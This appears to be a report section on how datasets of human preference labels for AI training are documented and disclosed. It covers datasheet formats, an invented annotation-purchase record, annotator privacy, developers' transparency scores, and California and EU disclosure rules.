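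*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes that each dataset come with a datasheet, just as each electronic component comes with a sheet of its characteristics and test results. Dataset makers fill it in by answering questions that range from why they created the dataset to who will maintain it. A few questions concern annotation, such as who collected the data, how much they earned, and whether the makers kept the raw data. None covers the annotators' backgrounds, although Gebru and colleagues note that these may matter for language data.

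The researchers tested their questions with product teams at two American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the form. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about compliance with factual ones. A buyer can also ask a vendor factual questions. "What did annotators earn per hour, including reading time?" will probably get a more useful answer than "Was the pay fair?"

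Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) describe a shorter format in *Data Cards*. They developed it at Google, where they worked with 12 teams to write 22 cards. Their template covers 31 themes. They recommend filling in the card during the work and giving each field to the person best placed to answer it. Readers also wanted to know whether a missing fact was secret or unknown. This distinction helps a buyer, who can negotiate for a fact the vendor is withholding but may have to run a test if the vendor doesn't know it.

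### CrowdWorkSheets, stage by stage

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) covers annotators in the most detail. It groups 25 questions into five stages and illustrates them with an invented project in which annotators rate 20,000 tweets for toxicity.

At the task formulation stage, the developer writes down which parts of the task are subjective, what it assumes about annotators, how it chose and tested the wording, what risks the work poses, and the exact instructions. In the invented project, each member of the research team does 50 tasks. Annotators then try several versions of the instructions, and the team keeps the wording that causes the least confusion. The team would probably find that some people think a "better" answer about the neighbour on blood thinners means a safer one, while others think it means a kinder one.

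The questions on selecting annotators cover which perspectives the developer favoured or screened out, whether it chose people by demographic traits, and whether the annotators included members of the communities a model could affect. The invented team looks for people who have experienced online harassment and wants at least 10% of its annotators to be over 65. It also rejects anyone who doesn't mark several plainly toxic tweets as toxic. This test builds the team's idea of toxicity into the data, but later users can read about the test and decide whether to accept it.

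Professional training isn't always an advantage. Díaz and colleagues cite research in which medical experts were more likely than laypeople to wrongly mark a text as stating a medical relationship, because they already knew the relationship was real. A buyer of medical preference data should therefore find out both the experts' qualifications and the exact question they were asked.

The developer records which platform it used and why, whether the platform could supply the right people, how annotators could ask questions, and what they earned. It also needs to define how pay was calculated, because in one study that Díaz and colleagues cite, counting unpaid work lowered the median wage on Amazon Mechanical Turk from $3.76 an hour to $2.83.

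At the analysis stage, the developer explains how it defined and measured quality, whether it looked for patterns in disagreements, and how the individual labels relate to the final ones. At release, it explains whether the labels may go out of date, whether it will control how others use them, and whether annotators can withdraw their work. A label about blood thinners, for example, could become wrong when medical advice changes. Withdrawal is harder to offer, because the vendor has to know which annotator made each label, and deleting labels from the file doesn't remove their effect on a model already trained on them.

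CrowdWorkSheets suits a team that runs its own job on a crowdwork platform. When a developer buys annotations from a vendor, neither could answer all 25 questions alone, because the developer knows why it wanted certain annotators and the vendor knows who did the work. Its example is invented, so it doesn't show that busy teams would answer in this much detail.

### Proposals for preference data, rubrics and AI labels

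Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list 11 things that companies should disclose to the public or to auditors when they use RLHF for high-stakes systems. Five concern the human feedback and the model before it:

- the data used to train the model before RLHF
- how the company selected and trained the people giving feedback
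- how it chose the examples they judged, and any protection against sabotage if these came from a public app
- the type of feedback, such as comparisons or scores
- quality checks and agreement between annotators

The other six items cover the reward model, the finished model, audits, expected risks and later monitoring. They include how the developer handled disagreement in training, such as by treating it as noise, which a vendor could not report. A vendor may deliver every individual label, but the minority's choices have little effect if the developer trains only on the majority's. The list is broad, however, and a developer could satisfy the item on quality checks with one vague paragraph.

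Two papers from 2026 suggest more specific additions. Coyne complains that technical reports often give only some of the reasons for their design choices, or none. A record could at least state which of the three roles Coyne describes was given to the annotators, since the role affects how to merge their labels. Coyne thinks a majority label is usually enough when annotators extend the designers' judgment, but not when they supply evidence about a community's views.

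Besides repeated items, Ghafouri and colleagues want datasets to include reworded questions and answers shown in random order. They note that datasets more widely used than PRISM and PluriHarms lack repeated and reworded items. To check whether the order of answers affected annotators' choices, the file must also record which answer appeared first.

Some recent papers document parts of this process well. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, a 2026 paper on training models to write rubrics, includes the full guidelines for its 16 annotators. Each annotator first judged 20 practice pairs, for which the researchers had agreed on gold answers after long discussion. At least three people then compared each pair of reports, with no ties allowed, and the majority decided. Annotators could also mark their confidence as low, medium or high, which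 the researchers used to find pairs to recheck.

*ARISE-RL* (2026) reports that six experts wrote its rubric criteria, three for travel planning and three for research and academic writing. They were colleagues of the researchers and received no outside payment. Their handbook required each criterion to be a single claim that someone could check independently, with a clear rule for passing. For the neighbour's question, "advises going to hospital today" would qualify, but "responds safely and kindly" would not. Small teams working with colleagues can record such details far more easily than a vendor with thousands of contractors.

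*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha et al., 2025) extends documentation to labels from AI models. Its framework, DataRubrics, treats the model's prompts as annotation guidelines. It also calls for evidence that the model is good at the task, such as results on a similar test or a comparison with high-quality human labels. DataRubrics has ten dimensions, including annotators, guidelines and quality checks, and is designed so that a reviewer or a language model can use it to assess a dataset paper.

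### What the general formats leave out

The general formats are poorly suited to describing the model that wrote the answers. Bender and colleagues recommend that documentation for text generated by an algorithm describe the people whose language it was trained on. This is close to impossible for a chatbot trained on much of the internet, and the model's name and version would be more useful. In the OLMo experiments, differences between the models that wrote the preferred and rejected answers explained most of the variation in sycophancy.

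Documentation can also easily miss changes to the guidelines. CrowdWorkSheets has a question about the precise instructions, but none about earlier versions or which labels each version affected. Gebru and colleagues say datasheets aren't meant for version tracking, though they recommend a new datasheet whenever the dataset changes. The proposals cover calibration even less. Data statements include annotators' relevant training, but not the results of practice rounds or the rules that changed because of them.

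Datasheets cover removing items, but a developer could describe its own filtering honestly without knowing that the vendor had already discarded a sixth of the work. Merging labels is the best covered of these subjects, since CrowdWorkSheets and Casper et al. both include it.

### A record for 10,000 pairs

Suppose a developer buys 10,000 pairs of answers to everyday health questions, and each pair has three preference labels. The vendor collected 12,000 pairs and removed 2,000. The table shows what a short record of this purchase might contain.

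| Field and entry | Problem it could expose | Who holds the fact | How the buyer could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Role:** annotators apply the developer's health policy | Selection or filters that don't suit the role | Developer | Compare the role with the instructions and filters |
| **Answer models:** the March test model wrote both answers in 7,000 pairs, and an older model wrote one answer in 3,000 | Annotators favour one model's style | Developer | Consult its own logs |
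| **Annotators:** 120 people with arbitrary numbers, 45 of them nurses or doctors; the busiest ten made 35% of the judgments | A few people dominate, or experts are missing | Vendor or subcontractor | Count labels per number and have an auditor check licences |
| **Guidelines:** version 1 for 4,000 pairs; version 2, which puts medical safety above tone, for 6,000 | Batches that contradict each other | Developer has the text, vendor knows when annotators received it | Compare the same people's choices under both versions |
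| **Calibration:** 150 people judged 50 practice pairs twice; their match with the gold answers rose from 64% to 83%, and 30 people failed | Annotators learned the reviewer's tastes | Vendor | Have an outside doctor judge the practice pairs |
| **Gold tasks:** 5% of the work, with answers from the developer's doctors | Tests that are too easy or wrong | Developer has the answers, vendor has the results | Read the tasks and the results |
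| **Merging:** the majority of three labels wins, and the file keeps all three | Majority outvotes the only expert | Vendor | Recalculate the merged labels |
| **Exclusions:** 1,500 pairs with split votes and 500 with suspected AI use; unanimous pairs rose from 60% to 69% | Inflated agreement and missing hard questions | Vendor | Ask for the excluded pairs and judge a sample |
| **Corrections:** reviewers changed 900 labels, and the vendor kept the originals | Reviewers' tastes replace annotators' | Vendor | Compare the labels before and after |
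| **Repeated pairs:** 15 per person, with the same choice 84% of the time | Guessing | Vendor | Recalculate the figure from the file |
| **AI use:** banned, but the true amount is unknown | A chatbot's preferences | Annotators | Look for people who nearly always agree with one chatbot |
| **Pay and time:** $45 an hour on average, including reading time; six minutes per judgment | Rushed or unpaid work | Vendor, though its timers may be wrong | Compare with normal reading speed and survey annotators anonymously |

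Suppose the neighbour's question was in the first batch, and two annotators chose the warm answer while one chose the urgent one. The merged label favours the warm answer. The developer can see from the record that version 1 of the guidelines applied, and from the individual labels that the annotator who disagreed was a nurse. The developer could then have doctors review every pair in that batch on which the annotators split. If 31% of the batch's 4,000 pairs were split, as in the whole delivery, the doctors would review 1,240 pairs instead of 10,000. They would still miss any pair on which all three annotators made the same mistake.

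The developer can check the merged labels exactly by recalculating them, but its test for AI use would catch only the heaviest users. The vendor supplies most of the entries and has a commercial interest in how they look. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains, and the same is true of this record.

### Do people fill in these forms?

Early studies found that human-labelled data was often poorly documented. *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019) examined papers in social computing that used human-labelled training data. None of the papers that used crowdworkers mentioned their pay, and only 8 of the 74 with original labels linked to the data. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) looked at a wider range of fields and found 45 papers with original human labels. Most gave no information about pay, and about half didn't give enough detail to show whether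 the labellers had any instructions beyond the question itself. These papers applied machine learning to some other problem, so their authors may have taken less care over documentation than people who publish datasets for others to use.

Gebru and colleagues reported by early 2020 that academics had begun publishing datasheets and that Microsoft, Google and IBM were running internal pilots. Since 2023, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has required authors in its datasets track to disclose their use of language models, and in 2025 it added a checklist and a standard format for describing datasets. According to Winata and colleagues, two other leading conferences, ICML and ICLR, required no such forms for dataset papers.

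Winata and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to examine dataset papers from eight conferences. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of papers describing guidelines and quality checks rose at several of the conferences, but reporting on annotators' demographics remained sparse and inconsistent. At NeurIPS, accepted and rejected papers were about equally likely to describe guidelines. Winata and colleagues take this as a sign that the conference's policy influences everyone who submits, but it could also mean that reviewers give such descriptions little weight.

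They also had experts assess 100 NeurIPS papers, with a second expert checking each assessment. They then rechecked 100 of the experts' answers with help from GPT-4.1 mini and found that 26% were wrong. Many of the errors were human annotations mistaken for a model's. The sample is small, and the recheck may have missed errors that the experts and the model shared. Still, if two experts can read a paper and misidentify whether people or a model labelled the data, its documentation is probably not clear enough for a buyer.

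All these studies cover published papers. The records that vendors give AI companies in private could be much better or much worse.

### Cost and empty answers

Documentation takes time, and Gebru and colleagues also mention the risk of disclosing proprietary information by accident. The direct cost may be modest. In the invented purchase, 36,000 judgments at six minutes each take 3,600 hours, or $162,000 in pay at $45 an hour. If the vendor's staff spent 40 hours on the record at $100 an hour, they would add $4,000, or about 2.5% of that pay. The repeated pairs would add another $8,100. Documentation would cost much more if the vendor had to reconstruct the record afterwards from chat messages and spreadsheets.

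Ghafouri and colleagues concede that full checks would be expensive, and leave open how little testing would be enough to improve the data.

Datasheet questions are easy to answer without giving much information. *WebQA*, a 2021 dataset of questions about web text and images, has a datasheet that lists the crowdworkers' average pay as more than $13 an hour. Its makers answered "No" when asked whether the dataset relates to people, which allowed them to skip the questions about notice and consent. That answer is defensible if the question refers only to people the data describes, but readers learn little about the crowdworkers who wrote the dataset's questions.

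The NeurIPS checklist includes a question about the instructions and pay given to crowdworkers and other human participants. *A Large-Scale Dataset and Benchmark* (2026), which presents a protein dataset, correctly marks this question as not applicable because software did the annotation. Developers of a preference dataset labeled only by GPT-4 could accurately give the same answer to this question and leave out the prompts that served as instructions.

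Researchers disagree about whether software should help with documentation. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they hope that writing one will make people think about their choices. Winata and colleagues want language models to help assess documentation because reviewers have too much to read. Software could take the counts, dates and guideline versions for a vendor's record from the logs, but a person would still have to explain why the vendor removed 1,500 pairs with split votes.

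### Can a record identify the annotators?

The details that make a record useful can also identify annotators. Suppose the 120 annotators come from four countries, and the record sorts them by two genders, five age groups and three occupations. This gives 4 × 2 × 5 × 3 = 120 combinations, or one person per combination on average. Someone who knew that an Irish nurse in her sixties had worked on the project could probably find her number and read every choice she made. Annotators who fear losing their jobs for talking to journalists have good reason to worry about being identified this way.

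Bender and Friedman suggest asking annotators for permission to publish such details and giving ranges instead of exact values. Bender and colleagues recommend reporting demographics only for the whole dataset. This protects annotators better, but the developer could no longer see that the one person who chose the urgent answer was a nurse. A compromise is to attach a single broad field to each label, such as whether the annotator is a clinician, which would divide the annotators into groups of 45 and 75.

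Grouped statistics can still reveal an individual's choices if the vendor updates them. Suppose the 45 clinicians choose the warmer answer 30% of the time on average. One of them leaves, and the average for the other 44 is 29%. Anyone with both figures can calculate that the person who left chose the warmer answer 74% of the time (45 × 30 − 44 × 29 = 74). The vendor can prevent this by updating the figures only after several people have joined or left.

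Another option is to give different readers different amounts of detail. The public might see the guidelines and overall totals, while the developer also gets arbitrary ID numbers for workers and the clinician field. An auditor could see names and licences, in line with the private disclosure that Casper and colleagues propose. If 5 of the 45 clinicians had no licence, an auditor who checked 15 at random would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one of them, without the developer needing to see any names.

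Some facts should stay restricted even if they identify nobody. For example, annotators who could read the gold tasks in advance would find it easier to cheat. Pushkarna and colleagues warn more generally that too much transparency can help people who want to attack an AI system.

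## What do companies disclose, and what does the law require?

A developer with a complete record of a purchase can still keep it private. The broadest comparison of what developers publish is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for lowest, at 14.

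The fall is partly due to a change in the indicators. Several became harder to meet in 2025, according to the project's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But companies also became less willing to take part. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report on themselves fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven that did, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The researchers compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic, from public documents.

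### Three points for human data

Three of the 100 indicators concern data that people wrote or labelled for the model:

- **Sources:** the developer names its five largest sources of new human-generated data, such as an in-house team or a particular vendor.
- **Instructions:** it discloses the instructions it gave to each of those sources.
- **Labour practices:** it gives the workers' pay, any country where at least 25% of them live, and the protections they have.

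A developer could earn all three points and still leave out much of what a buyer would want to know. For example, India and Egypt together supplied 35% of the annotators for the coding part of HelpSteer3, but under the 25% rule Nvidia would have had to name only the United States. When a vendor manages the workers, the relevant indicator covers only the instructions the developer gave the vendor, so the disclosure would not have included Surge AI's own list of banned websites. None of the three indicators covers annotators' qualifications, calibration or agreement.

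Even so, few companies earned these points. Of the ten with the highest overall scores, IBM and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, earned all three. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, earned two. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba earned none.

### Did the high scorers use annotators?

In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM states that it acquired no new human-generated data for its Granite models, and it answers the questions about instructions and labour with "not applicable". The scoring rules give credit for these answers, and the disclosure is useful. But IBM's three points and OpenAI's zero don't show which company documents its annotators better.

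Human judgments may still have shaped Granite. IBM licenses data from four companies, including Scale. If that data already had human labels, the Index would count it as licensed rather than new, and IBM wouldn't need to describe the annotators. IBM also used other models, including Mixtral and Phi-3.5, to generate training data for purposes such as harmlessness. Any human preferences those models had learned could have passed into Granite through that data.

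AI21 is the only one of the ten that earned all three points by describing actual annotators. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* describes an in-house team in Israel, paid between $60,000 and $150,000 depending on the role. The team rates answers for problems such as bias, toxicity and factual errors, rewrites poor ones, and compares new models with old ones. The researchers gave AI21 the point for instructions even though it summarised them instead of publishing the exact text.

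Some of AI21's answers warrant a little caution. The company states that an early version of its model wrote the answers that people chose between, which would be useful to anyone studying the data. But the sentence nearly matches a sample answer from the Index, with AI21's model names filled in. AI21 also left human annotation out of its general list of ways it acquires data. Its statement about the early model may well be true, but it is weaker evidence than an account in the company's own words.

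Writer used human annotators to rank model answers by helpfulness, accuracy and how well they matched the user's intent, according to Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*. The annotators had a structured rubric, detailed onboarding, and feedback on early rounds to calibrate their judgments. Writer also reports 20 million pairs of "alignment data", which the researchers interpret as preference pairs. Even at one minute per pair, judging them all would take about 333,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for 167 people. Software may well have produced many of the labels, but Writer gives no breakdown.

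Writer didn't name its annotation providers clearly enough to earn the point for sources. It earned the point for labour practices by stating that it was "not aware" of them, an answer the rules explicitly accept. AI21 earned the same point by disclosing a salary range for its annotators.

One argument for the rule is that an admission of ignorance is more informative than silence, because it separates facts the developer is withholding from facts it never had. In Writer's case, the admission also fits the usual division of work, in which the developer knows the instructions and the vendor knows the pay. But the rule gives a developer no reason to ask its vendor. Anthropic also received no credit for describing its standards for crowdworkers' wellbeing, because it disclosed no pay. The total score is therefore a poor guide to how much a developer knows about its annotators or how well it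 treats them.

The same pattern appeared in 2024. Wan and colleagues note that human labour was one of the subjects on which companies disclosed the most new information that year, and that several did so by clarifying that they used none. IBM, AI21 and Writer also sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may demand more documentation than consumers do, or these companies may depend less on human preferences and so have less to hide.

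### Why the others disclosed so little

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* marks all three indicators "Not disclosed" and gives no reason. Its answers on data mention annotators only in a sentence about information that users and "human trainers and researchers" provide or generate. That sentence doesn't specify whether the trainers are employees or contractors. OpenAI published much more in 2022 about the labelers for InstructGPT.

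Meta also answered "Not disclosed" three times. It still earned a point in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* for listing the ways it acquires data, although the list doesn't mention annotators. A reader could conclude that Llama 4 was trained without annotators, which would be surprising because Meta collected at least a million human comparisons for Llama 2.

Anthropic and Google explain why they don't disclose more. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic gets human data from internal teams and various vendors, but withholds further details to protect its intellectual property and competitive position. The researchers did not count the instructions in Anthropic's older RLHF research as disclosure because it was unclear whether the company still used them. That seems right, since guidelines often change during a single project.

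Google cites security as its reason for withholding details. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, it argues that detailed information about training data would help attackers reconstruct or manipulate it. This is a reasonable concern for web data, since an attacker who knows which sites Google uses could plant text on them. It also applies somewhat to vendors' names, because a saboteur could apply for a job at one of the vendors. But it's hard to see how an attacker would benefit from learning what annotators earn. Google describes its general policy for such work, which includes paying everyone above the local living wage, but it earned no point because a general policy doesn't establish what happened during work on Gemini 2.5.

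The remaining companies reveal little more than that they use annotators. According to Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, Amazon collects human preferences and writes guidelines to train annotators, but does not publish the guidelines. CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* describes annotators who check answers when a model repeatedly fails to solve a problem, but it is unclear who employs them. CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* records no information for any of the three indicators, yet it quotes DeepSeek's own research about annotators who edited model-written examples. The researchers compiled the Alibaba and DeepSeek reports themselves, so these companies had less opportunity to add missing information.

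The table covers the ten companies with the highest overall scores.

| Company and model | Sources | Instructions | Labour practices | What the company disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No new human-generated data |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | In-house team in Israel, with its tasks and salary range |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Annotators' tasks and criteria, but no knowledge of labour practices |
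| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Internal teams and unnamed vendors, with wellbeing standards |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Human preference data and a general labour policy |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 0 | 0 | 0 | Human preference data and unpublished guidelines |
| OpenAI, o3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A mention of "human trainers" |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A mention of annotators who edited examples |
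| Meta, Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing about the annotators |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A mention of annotators who checked answers |

Together, the ten companies earned 8 of a possible 30 points. IBM earned 3 of those 8 points by stating that it had acquired no such data.

### California's twelve topics

The Index is voluntary, but California law now requires some disclosure. Under AB 2013, passed in 2024, developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must publish a summary of their training data on their websites. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. The act's definition of training includes fine-tuning, so it covers preference data.

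The summary must address twelve topics. The table shows how a developer might answer them for the invented purchase of 10,000 pairs of health answers.

| Topic in AB 2013 | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | An annotation vendor |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help the model answer health questions |
| Number of data points, which may be a general range | 10,000 to 50,000 |
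| Types of data points | Preference labels |
| Whether the data has copyright, trademark or patent protection, or is all in the public domain | Some may have copyright protection |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Bought |
| Whether they include personal information | Possibly, in some prompts |
| Whether they include aggregate consumer information | No |
| Any cleaning or other changes by the developer, and their purpose | Removal of duplicates, to avoid repetition |
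| When the data was collected | March to May 2026 |
| When the developer first used the datasets | June 2026 |
| Whether the developer used synthetic data | Yes, models wrote the answers |

The act mentions labels under the fourth topic. For datasets with labels, "types of data points" means the types of labels, so a developer might meet this requirement by writing only "preference labels". The developer doesn't have to disclose who chose the labels, what instructions they had, what they earned or how often they agreed with each other.

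Two other topics are less useful than they look. The ninth covers changes made by the developer, so in the invented purchase the developer could arguably leave out the vendor's removal of 2,000 pairs before delivery. The first covers "sources or owners". Under terms like Anthropic's, the developer owns the finished labels, so it might try to name itself as the owner and omit the vendor. A court might reject that reading, but the wording does not rule it out.

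A real summary would also be less specific than the table, because the act calls for a high-level summary of all the datasets, and a large developer may have thousands. A phrase such as "data from annotation vendors" could easily be the only mention of the health purchase. The public would then learn that paid people shaped the model, but not that the guidelines changed partway through or that some of the annotators were clinicians.

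Alibaba Cloud's *Training data disclosure statement* (2026), last updated three days after California's deadline, lists "data provided by data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the sources for its Qwen and Wan models. This clarifies a little of what the Index found unclear, since it shows that at least some of Alibaba's data labelers work for outside services or as contractors. But the phrase would fit almost any developer that buys preference data, and Anthropic used the same one in its 2025 system card for Claude 4. It is still more informative than OpenAI's "human trainers", which could describe employees.

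The act sets no penalty, so California would probably have to enforce it through general laws on unfair competition. Proving that a vague summary breaks the law could be hard, because the act requires only a high-level one.

### xAI's challenge to the law

In December 2025, shortly before AB 2013's disclosure requirement began, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block the law. It argued that details of its datasets are trade secrets, so forcing it to publish them takes its property without compensation. It also argued that the law violates its right to free speech by compelling it to make statements.

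Trade secret law generally protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, if the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Annotation guidelines could easily qualify. A developer may pay for batches it has to discard before it finds instructions that produce good labels. If it had to publish those instructions, a competitor could copy them without paying for the failed batches.

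The trade-secret argument is much weaker for the information AB 2013 covers. A competitor would gain very little from learning that a developer bought between 10,000 and 50,000 preference labels. The argument is somewhat stronger for a vendor's name, because good annotators are scarce and a competitor might try to hire the same ones. Pay, which the law doesn't cover, is often hard to claim as a secret because vendors advertise their rates to recruit workers. A company may also struggle to show that it made reasonable efforts to protect its project manuals if its vendor leaves them in public Google Docs.

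The free-speech argument depends partly on the kind of statement the law compels. American courts generally give governments more freedom to require plain facts about a product, such as a food's ingredients, than to require opinions. The number of labels and the dates of collection are plain facts. Explaining how a dataset furthers a system's purpose takes more judgment, though a developer could do it in one neutral sentence.

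In March 2026, a federal district court denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the lawsuit. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The appeal is about whether to suspend the law for now, so it may not settle whether the law is constitutional. If xAI eventually wins on trade secrets, a stricter law requiring developers to publish guidelines would be even harder to defend.

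### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, following a template from the European Commission. They must also keep confidential technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request.

The public template covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, so developers can't leave out preference data just because they used it late. But the template sorts data mainly by source, such as public datasets, private datasets, web crawling, users and synthetic data. It has no section for human labels, and developers don't have to publish annotation guidelines or describe annotators.

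The difference in detail is clear from a July 2026 copy of Google's Gemini summary. The form has separate fields for the names, purposes and behaviour of web crawlers and for the period of collection, but no equivalent fields for annotators. For the collection period, Google gives the knowledge cut-off of Gemini 3 Pro, January 2025. From that date, readers can infer roughly where the model's general knowledge ends, but not when annotators judged its answers or which guidelines applied.

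The confidential documentation must give more detail, including the type and origin of the data, how the developer obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered it, and how the developer looked for unsuitable sources and biases. The list for general-purpose models doesn't specifically mention labelling. A separate list for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, does include labelling procedures, so lawmakers were aware of the subject.

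The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the Act, fills part of this gap. Its documentation form covers the methods and resources used to annotate data. An official could reasonably expect a developer to explain whether it used a vendor, how many people did the work and what rules they followed. But the form doesn't require the guidelines themselves, individual labels or results on gold tasks. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so both have to show in other ways that their documentation meets the Act's requirements.

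The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, while developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Amazon may not have published the required public summary for its Nova 2 model. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, assesses these summaries for qualities such as completeness and clarity. Its *Amazon Nova 2* gives the model's publication date as 2 December 2025, too late for the extra time allowed to older models. The evaluators couldn't find a public summary for it. They may have missed one, but then the public would probably struggle to find it too. Amazon may also have published one since.

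### Who gets to know what

The public, regulators and developers receive different amounts of information under these rules. The table compares what each group receives for a typical purchase of preference data. The entries for regulators assume that the developer uses the Code of Practice form.

| Fact | Public, under California or EU rules | EU regulators, on request | Developer, from its vendor |
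|---|---|---|---|
| Use of human preference labels | Usually, in general terms | Yes | Yes |
| Vendor's name | Perhaps, as a source in California | Probably, as part of the data's origin | Yes, though a subcontractor may be unknown |
| Annotation guidelines | No | In outline | Yes, except for rules the vendor added |
| Annotators' qualifications | No | Perhaps, in a description of resources | A general promise, with details if the developer asks |
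| Pay and location | No | Perhaps | Only if the developer asks |
| Labels the vendor removed | No | Perhaps, as part of filtering | Only if the developer asks |

Confidential disclosure answers some of the companies' objections. Anthropic could show its guidelines to an official without giving them to a competitor, and Google could name its vendors without helping a saboteur. Confidentiality also protects annotators whom a detailed public record might identify. But outsiders have to trust that regulators read the documents and recognise the gaps. Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices* warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour confidential disclosure, which it considers insufficient to build public trust. The report covers the effects of AI models after release, but the concern applies equally to their training data.

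A regulator also depends on what the vendor told the developer. AB 2013 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that make AI systems, and normally not to vendors that only sell labels. If a regulator asked Writer what its annotators earned, Writer could truthfully repeat that it doesn't know. A supplier on Anthropic's standard terms might already have deleted the log showing which account edited a disputed label a year earlier.

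Disclosure laws could still change what vendors tell developers. A developer that expects to be asked how its data was annotated has a reason to require that information in its next vendor contract. For the pairs about patients on blood thinners, it could require the vendor to keep the guideline dates, the clinicians' licence checks and the discarded labels for as long as the model is on sale. The current rules don't require this, so a developer can also comply by describing its source as an annotation vendor and asking the vendor for nothing more.
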